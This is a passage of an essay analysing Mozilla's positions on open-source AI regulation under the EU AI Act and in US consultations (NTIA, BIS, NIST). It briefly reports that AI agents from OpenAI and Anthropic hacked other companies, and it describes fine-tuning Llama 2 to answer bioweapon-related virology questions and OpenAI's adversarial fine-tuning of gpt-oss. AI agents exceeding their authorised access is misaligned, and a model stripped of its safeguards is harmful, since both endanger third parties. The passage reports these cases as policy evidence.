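| Licence definition | Only licences that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition | Similar, but the Commission also accepts proportionate safety restrictions |
| Required components | A minimum list in the law, perhaps with weights and training data | A list in the law with weights, architecture and usage information, but only a summary of the training data |
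| Commercial threshold | A clear rule, perhaps based on revenue | No revenue threshold; a developer who monetises the model loses the exemption |
| Shared responsibility | Duties for original developers, and information for downstream ones | Both are in Article 53, but open developers need not supply the information |
| Case-by-case judgement | Regulators to weigh hard cases individually | Fixed conditions in the Act, with individual assessment under the guidelines |

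The commercial rule departs furthest from Mozilla's idea that duties should scale with a developer's resources. A huge company that gives a model away to attract customers to its other products can qualify for the exemption, while a small co-operative that charges five euros per download generally cannot. The Commission relaxed the rule only for transactions between microenterprises, the EU's smallest class of firm.

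On shared responsibility, the Commission also protected small firms that adapt models. They become providers of a new general-purpose model only if they use more than about a third of the compute that went into the original, which few do. But if a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market and a European firm builds the model into a product anyway, the firm becomes the model's provider. It would then have to document a model it did not train, which is what Mozilla originally objected to in the Commission's 2021 draft.

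Gahntz wrote Mozilla's assessment, published on 11 August 2025, shortly after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. He welcomed the duties because large labs could no longer pass all responsibility to smaller developers. He wrote that the Commission's template for the training summary "falls short of expectations in many respects", though he noted that parts of it mirrored recommendations Mozilla had developed with Open Future. He did not say whether the open-source exemption was too wide or too narrow.

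Mozilla also helped write a guide with Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025). It explains how to tell whether a model is general-purpose or has systemic risk, which duties follow and when an exemption applies, and it includes an interactive flowchart. In 2023 Mozilla had complained that developers could not tell how the draft applied to them. The final law is clearer, but developers evidently still need help applying it.

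### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission could not enforce these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes or a recall, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office exercises these powers, and the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when they took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

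The first enforcement case does not concern open licences. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other companies, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. No dispute over an open model seems to have become public, perhaps partly because providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That deadline applies to most of the open models that people argued about during the Act's negotiation.

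The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change the open-source exemptions or the 10^25 threshold, but it postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

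Open systems are not exempt from the ban. It applies if a system is meant to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably get it to do so without significant technical modification and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. An open developer therefore has to build in safeguards before release. If people get round them, the provider must respond, but regulators should consider how it distributed the system, and a recital gives open-source release as an example.

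A less conspicuous change in the Omnibus allows fines for breaches of Article 25(4), which requires suppliers to high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and help they will give. Developers of open tools and components are exempt, but developers of open general-purpose models are not. If a volunteer group's model ends up in a recruitment product, the group may need a written agreement with the product's maker, even though Article 53(2) exempts it from preparing documentation for the same firm. It is hard to see how volunteers are supposed to sign agreements with people who merely downloaded their weights.

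The amended Article 25(2) also allows the sort of disclaimer that Mozilla told negotiators not to accept. If someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must help them comply, unless it has clearly specified that the system should not be changed in this way. A disclaimer does not remove the duties that Article 53 places on model providers, so the loophole is much smaller than the one the Council proposed in 2022.

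Mozilla's 2025 assessment predates all this. Gahntz mentioned a "potential revision" and calls to "stop the clock" on enforcement, and replied that good regulation and innovation complement each other. This suggests he was wary of weakening the law, but he wasn't commenting on the text that Parliament and the Council adopted eleven months later.

### Too narrow, or too generous?

Orrick's assessment of Article 2(12) is the best evidence that the relief is too narrow. In *Open Source and AI*, the French consultancy inno3 also concludes that the Act's wording reflects a narrow interpretation of open source. The most open developers have a further complaint, because they must write a summary of their training data even if they have published the entire dataset. Lawmakers kept this requirement because an open release may not reveal the data.

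Critics on the other side fear "open-washing", where a company claims the benefits of openness while withholding what matters. The reader who questioned the Open Source Initiative about the Code expected developers to look for the cheapest way to comply, and had co-written a paper predicting that the meaning of "sufficiently detailed summary" would become "a million dollar question". The Initiative's staff member called it absurd to equate open source AI with open weights, as one large company had done. The Commission's list of components comes close to equating the two, but its licence test would still exclude Llama. The exemption gives developers no reason to go beyond the minimum, because those who publish all their data get no more relief than those who publish none.

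Harris objected in 2023 that an exemption rewards developers for giving up control. This objection applies less to the final law than he might have feared. Article 53 contains no duty to prevent misuse, so waiving part of it does not make a model more dangerous. Harris described a stripped-down copy of Llama 2, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Meta would have had no systemic-risk duties for a model of that size even if it had kept the weights secret.

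His worry applies better to the 10^25 threshold. Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. They must count the compute used to generate those outputs, unless the outputs are publicly accessible, but they don't have to count the compute used to train the larger model. An open model can therefore gain much of a frontier model's ability, stay below the threshold and keep its exemption. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but people may already have downloaded the weights by then.

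## What did Mozilla tell the US government about open models?

Mozilla advised senators on principles and answered consultations by Commerce Department agencies, since Congress was not negotiating a bill like the AI Act. The agencies were considering limits on publishing model weights, an idea that had hardly come up in Brussels, and Mozilla used its American submissions mainly to argue against such limits.

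### Surman's advice to the Senate

In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums, closed meetings where senators heard from executives, researchers and advocates before writing legislation. Surman spoke on 8 November at the forum on privacy and liability.

In his written statement, *AI Insight Forum*, Surman (2023) asked for binding rules soon, and he did not want Congress to exempt small firms or open-source developers. But he opposed restrictive licensing, which would require companies to get the government's permission to develop powerful models. Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed licensing to a Senate committee that May. Surman warned that it would turn a few dominant companies into AI's "gatekeepers". That is plausible, because an application might cost a start-up about as much as it costs Google, and a volunteer project that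 isn't a legal entity may have nobody who can apply.

On liability, Surman applied the argument of Mozilla's EU brief, that duties should fall on whoever can meet them, to a hypothetical case. A company that provides mental health services fine-tunes a leading AI lab's model and offers it as a chatbot to people who are struggling. The chatbot's advice makes a user worse. (Something similar had just happened in 2023, when the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew a chatbot after it gave dieting tips.) Surman said that whether the lab or the company should be liable depends on where the fault arose and who could best have prevented it. A tendency to invent facts comes from the original training, so the lab can do most about it. But the lab may never have considered that advice harmless to most people could be dangerous to this company's patients.

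Surman therefore told senators to be sceptical of anyone who wanted to regulate AI only at the point of use. He did not say how a court should divide the blame when both causes are present, and he acknowledged that tracing a harm to its source inside a language model would take technical advances. He wanted a "proportionate approach" for open-source developers, so that fear of lawsuits would not paralyse community projects. He noted that a small non-profit is in a different position from a large company that releases open models as part of its business strategy.

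He also wanted a federal privacy law to be a leading part of any AI rules. Companies racing to train larger models have a reason to collect more personal data, and most of the US, unlike the EU, did not require a legal basis such as consent for training on it. Mozilla had endorsed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill that never reached a vote on the House floor. Until Congress passed something like it, Surman wanted the Federal Trade Commission to write its own rules.

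Schumer's group published its roadmap in May 2024. The senators supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and asked committees to consider whether AI developers and deployers needed clearer accountability standards. Their only request on open models was for a study of how different ways of releasing a model, from closed to fully open, affect policy. Mozilla could be content with all of this, but the roadmap was not binding.

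Mozilla was blunter in its post about the forum than Surman had been in his statement. It wrote that open-source AI faced a threat from "speculative fears about its potential misuse", and that proprietary technologies are "equally susceptible to abuse". Mozilla gave no figures to support this comparison.

### The letter on marginal risk

The Commerce Department soon asked for evidence on that question. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden had told it to report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defined these as general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons. In February 2024, the department's NTIA asked the public about the risks and benefits of open models of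 this kind and what the government should do about them. It received 332 comments.

Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, organised a joint letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, dated 25 March. Twenty-three organisations and 24 academics signed *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The organisations included a housing rights alliance, several market-oriented think tanks and EleutherAI. Joelle Pineau, who also ran AI research at Meta, signed as a professor at McGill University.

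The signatories mainly asked that policy rest on clear evidence of marginal risk. In its own comments, Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute, asked NTIA to apply the same test. The letter uses disinformation as an example. A propagandist can make fake photographs with an open image generator, but also with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's closed one, or with Photoshop, which people used to fake photographs long before either existed. The open model's marginal risk is only what it adds to these tools, such as pictures that DALL-E 3 would block. That added risk may be small, because most disinformation campaigns are not limited by the difficulty of making material, as two of the signatories had argued in earlier research.

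Disinformation is a convenient example, though, because office computers already have good substitutes for an open model. Someone who wants to modify a virus has no equivalent of Photoshop, so comparing open models with existing tools might give a different result in that case.

The signatories conceded that openness may sometimes make risks worse, but they opposed "heavy-handed approaches" such as broad export controls on weights. They compared these to the encryption controls that held back online commerce in the web's early years. They also suggested that courts might strike down controls on weights under the First Amendment, since courts had treated encryption source code as protected speech. The precedents are weaker than this suggests, because one of the two rulings they cited was later withdrawn, and because people can read source code to learn how a program works, which nobody can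 do with a file of weights.

Mozilla filed its own comments on 27 March. Mozilla (2024) said they explained the dimensions of openness and then argued that openness helps competition, science and independent scrutiny. Mozilla pointed to Google's decision to publish the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and to the open release of software for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs relatively little computing power. These are strong examples of the value of sharing research, but Google shared a design, and a government could restrict the weights of a dangerous model without restricting papers about how to build one.

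Mozilla also warned NTIA that rash decisions "may cause irreparable damage" to open-source AI, and later quoted that passage in its own *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*. But a government can repeal a bad restriction, even if some researchers have moved on by then, whereas nobody can recall published weights.

### Applications or models?

Mozilla's summary of the joint letter includes the line "Policy should focus more on AI applications, not models", which is nearly the opposite of what Surman had told the Senate less than five months earlier.

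The signatories were more careful than the summary. They preferred enforcing particular laws, such as those on civil rights, to broadly restricting general-purpose software, and they did not deny that model developers should have duties. Most of the conflict disappears once we separate duties on developers, which Surman was defending, from limits on publication, which the letter opposed. A law can impose such duties by requiring developers to test and document a model, and to answer for faults they could have fixed, while leaving them free to publish the weights.

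The distinction is harder to maintain for the most dangerous models. Surman wanted all projects, open or not, to meet "minimum criteria of responsible release". A developer presumably could not release a model that failed them, so the duty would become a limit on publication. Surman said that such criteria differ from effectively banning open source. That is true for nearly every model, but he did not say who would set the criteria or what should happen to a powerful model that failed them. Liability can have the same effect without a ban, because a developer who must pay for what strangers do with a model has good reason to keep the weights private.

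### NTIA's answer

NTIA's July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, adopted marginal risk as its test and made the test stricter. A risk counted only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technology and smaller models, and from open models already in circulation. The last comparison makes sense for a policy that can only stop future releases, but it also means the baseline rises with every release. Suppose each of five successive open models cuts the time an amateur needs to prepare an attack by 10% relative to the one before. No single release looks alarming, but together they cut the time by 41%. NTIA recognized part of this problem, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

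NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify either restricting open weights now or ruling out restrictions in the future. It found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It called the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear, and thought phishing might be the most significant near-term use. It also worried that a ban would cut off the research needed to settle such questions, and would achieve little if other countries kept releasing models.

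NTIA recommended monitoring instead of restrictions. The government would list specific risks and give each one indicators, thresholds and possible responses. It would pay particular attention to closed models, because open ones tend to match them months or years later. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". If a closed model proved good at designing pathogens, officials would know roughly how long they had before people could download something similar. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

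NTIA raised the main objection to waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model is dangerous "might arise only after" its release, when restricting it can no longer achieve much. Anyone who requires clear evidence of marginal risk before acting may therefore get it too late. NTIA's answer is the runway, which works only if officials test closed models early and have the legal power to act on what they find.

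Mozilla welcomed the report, including the monitoring and the emphasis on marginal risk. It asked the government to fund open-source AI, help its developers work out norms for responsible release, and involve the agencies that handle civil rights, competition and science. Mozilla did not address the problem of timing.

### The case for narrow controls

The most careful reply to the joint letter came two days later, in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*. The Center accepted that open models have large benefits and that marginal risk is the right thing to measure. But it thought that the abilities of models in early 2024 were a poor guide to what models would soon be able to do.

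Their best example was Evo, an open model that designs DNA, RNA and proteins. For safety, its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives) out of its training data. Less than a month after the release, somebody had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. The purpose was benign, since gene therapists use these viruses to deliver DNA, but the fine-tuning showed how quickly an outsider could add what the developers had left out. Researchers at MIT also spent $200 on computing to fine-tune the largest Llama 2 model so that it answered virology questions from users who said they were planning to release a bioweapon.

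The evidence that language models help with such plans was weak. In several small studies, people with access to a model did not plan attacks significantly better than people with only a search engine. But the Center pointed out that experts using GPT-4 scored higher on all five of OpenAI's measures. Chance alone would produce that result one time in 32 if the measures were independent, but all five came from the same people, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. The Center's stronger reply was that none of the studies had tested a model trained on virology for the purpose.

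The Center wanted the government to prepare narrow export controls that officials could use when needed, rather than impose them immediately. The controls would cover models that could substantially help someone revive an extinct virus with pandemic potential or create a new one. The Center also quoted the admission in the joint letter that openness may sometimes exacerbate risks.

Mozilla came closest to replying in October 2024, in comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Mozilla (2024) called export controls on open-source AI a "blunt instrument" that would obstruct research and competition and fail to protect national security because they would be hard to enforce. The objection about research and competition hardly applies to the Center's proposal, which would cover very few models, but the one about enforcement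 does apply, because a foreign developer can publish weights that no American official controls. The Center itself had asked NTIA to consider whether equally risky models would be available from such sources.

### Mozilla's later comments

The BIS consultation concerned a proposal that developers of the most powerful models report every quarter what they planned to train in the next six months. Mozilla asked what this would mean for a programmer who contributes in the evenings to an open project that later crosses the reporting threshold, and who may not know who started the project or where that person lives. It wanted BIS to define "planned" and review the threshold every six months. But it did not oppose the reporting, and suggested that BIS also ask developers about training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This fits Surman's 2023 position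 that developers should have duties even if the government does not restrict publication.

A month earlier, Mozilla (2024) had commented on draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about preventing the misuse of powerful models. Mozilla repeated the Joint Statement that Baker had signed, almost word for word, and complained that NIST assumed one company would control each model throughout its life. It proposed lighter requirements for smaller projects and admitted that these "may introduce additional risk". Its most useful suggestion was that NIST define "gradients of access", from using a model in a chat window, to fine-tuning it, to downloading it in full, and describe the risks of each.

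Mozilla also told NIST that the original developer of an open model has "no insight or control" over what others do with it, and in most cases is clearly separated by law from any resulting liabilities. In 2023, Harris had used the same lack of control to argue the opposite, that developers should not give up control so lightly. The remark about liability is hard to reconcile with Surman's chatbot example. If the mental health company had downloaded an open model, its patient would have been no better off, but the lab would usually not have been liable.

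President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration asked for advice on a national AI Action Plan. In its March response, Mozilla adapted its case to the new audience, arguing that open American models would lead to more of the world's products being built on American technology. It again opposed export controls on open models and asked for targeted measures against particular harms. MLex's *Mozilla calls for strong federal AI rules, open-source investment* (2025) reports that it also called for strong federal legislation. The White House's Action Plan, published in July, encouraged open-weight models and let developers decide how to release their models.

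### Open weights in 2026

When the US government did use export controls against AI models, it targeted closed ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

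Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, an essay for Fortune, wrote that this episode had alarmed governments and companies because it showed that one government could cut off technology that others depend on. He urged "middle powers" such as Canada and the EU to form a coalition around open-source AI, which they could own and run themselves. The usual objection to open models is that nobody can recall one if a criminal has it. The same property would protect a hospital in Toronto that relies on an open model, and Surman discussed only this benefit.

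He also wrote that transparency can make open-source AI safe and accountable by design. Mozilla's own figures suggest that few open models are that transparent. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

US policy has so far favoured open weights. In August the White House showed AI companies a framework under which they would voluntarily submit advanced models for cybersecurity testing before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that it would not apply to open-weight models. The AI Act does nearly the reverse, withdrawing its exemption from the most capable models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds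 that open models might face review later if their abilities leap forward. A review would do little good, however, once the weights were public. The details are uncertain because the White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, as Conner complained in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

The dispute over Chinese models is separate. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found no general ban by October, though US officials and companies were turning to procurement bans and technical defences against distillation. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The debate continued in November, when Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asked what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

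The case for leaving open models out of testing depends partly on how far they trail closed ones, and the gap is now small. In Mozilla's September report, the research group Epoch AI puts the average lag at about four months. Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months, based on data from the evaluator METR about how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete half the time. In these data the figure for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long:

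2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Four months is also how long NTIA would have to make policy. It took five months to consult the public and write its report, so a government that began to consider a new danger only when it appeared in a closed model would probably be too late. The government would need tests, thresholds and legal powers in place beforehand, roughly as the Johns Hopkins researchers recommended in 2024.

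We can't judge from a short lag alone how much misuse open models add, because that also depends on safeguards, which are easier to enforce on a closed model. OpenAI tried to measure the added risk before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model, as an attacker might, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of existing open models.

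That is evidence of low marginal risk for one model, and it was available before the weights were released, so NTIA's timing problem can be solved. But OpenAI chose to run the test and judged the result itself. It also measured the added risk against the open models of mid-2025, a baseline that has risen since.
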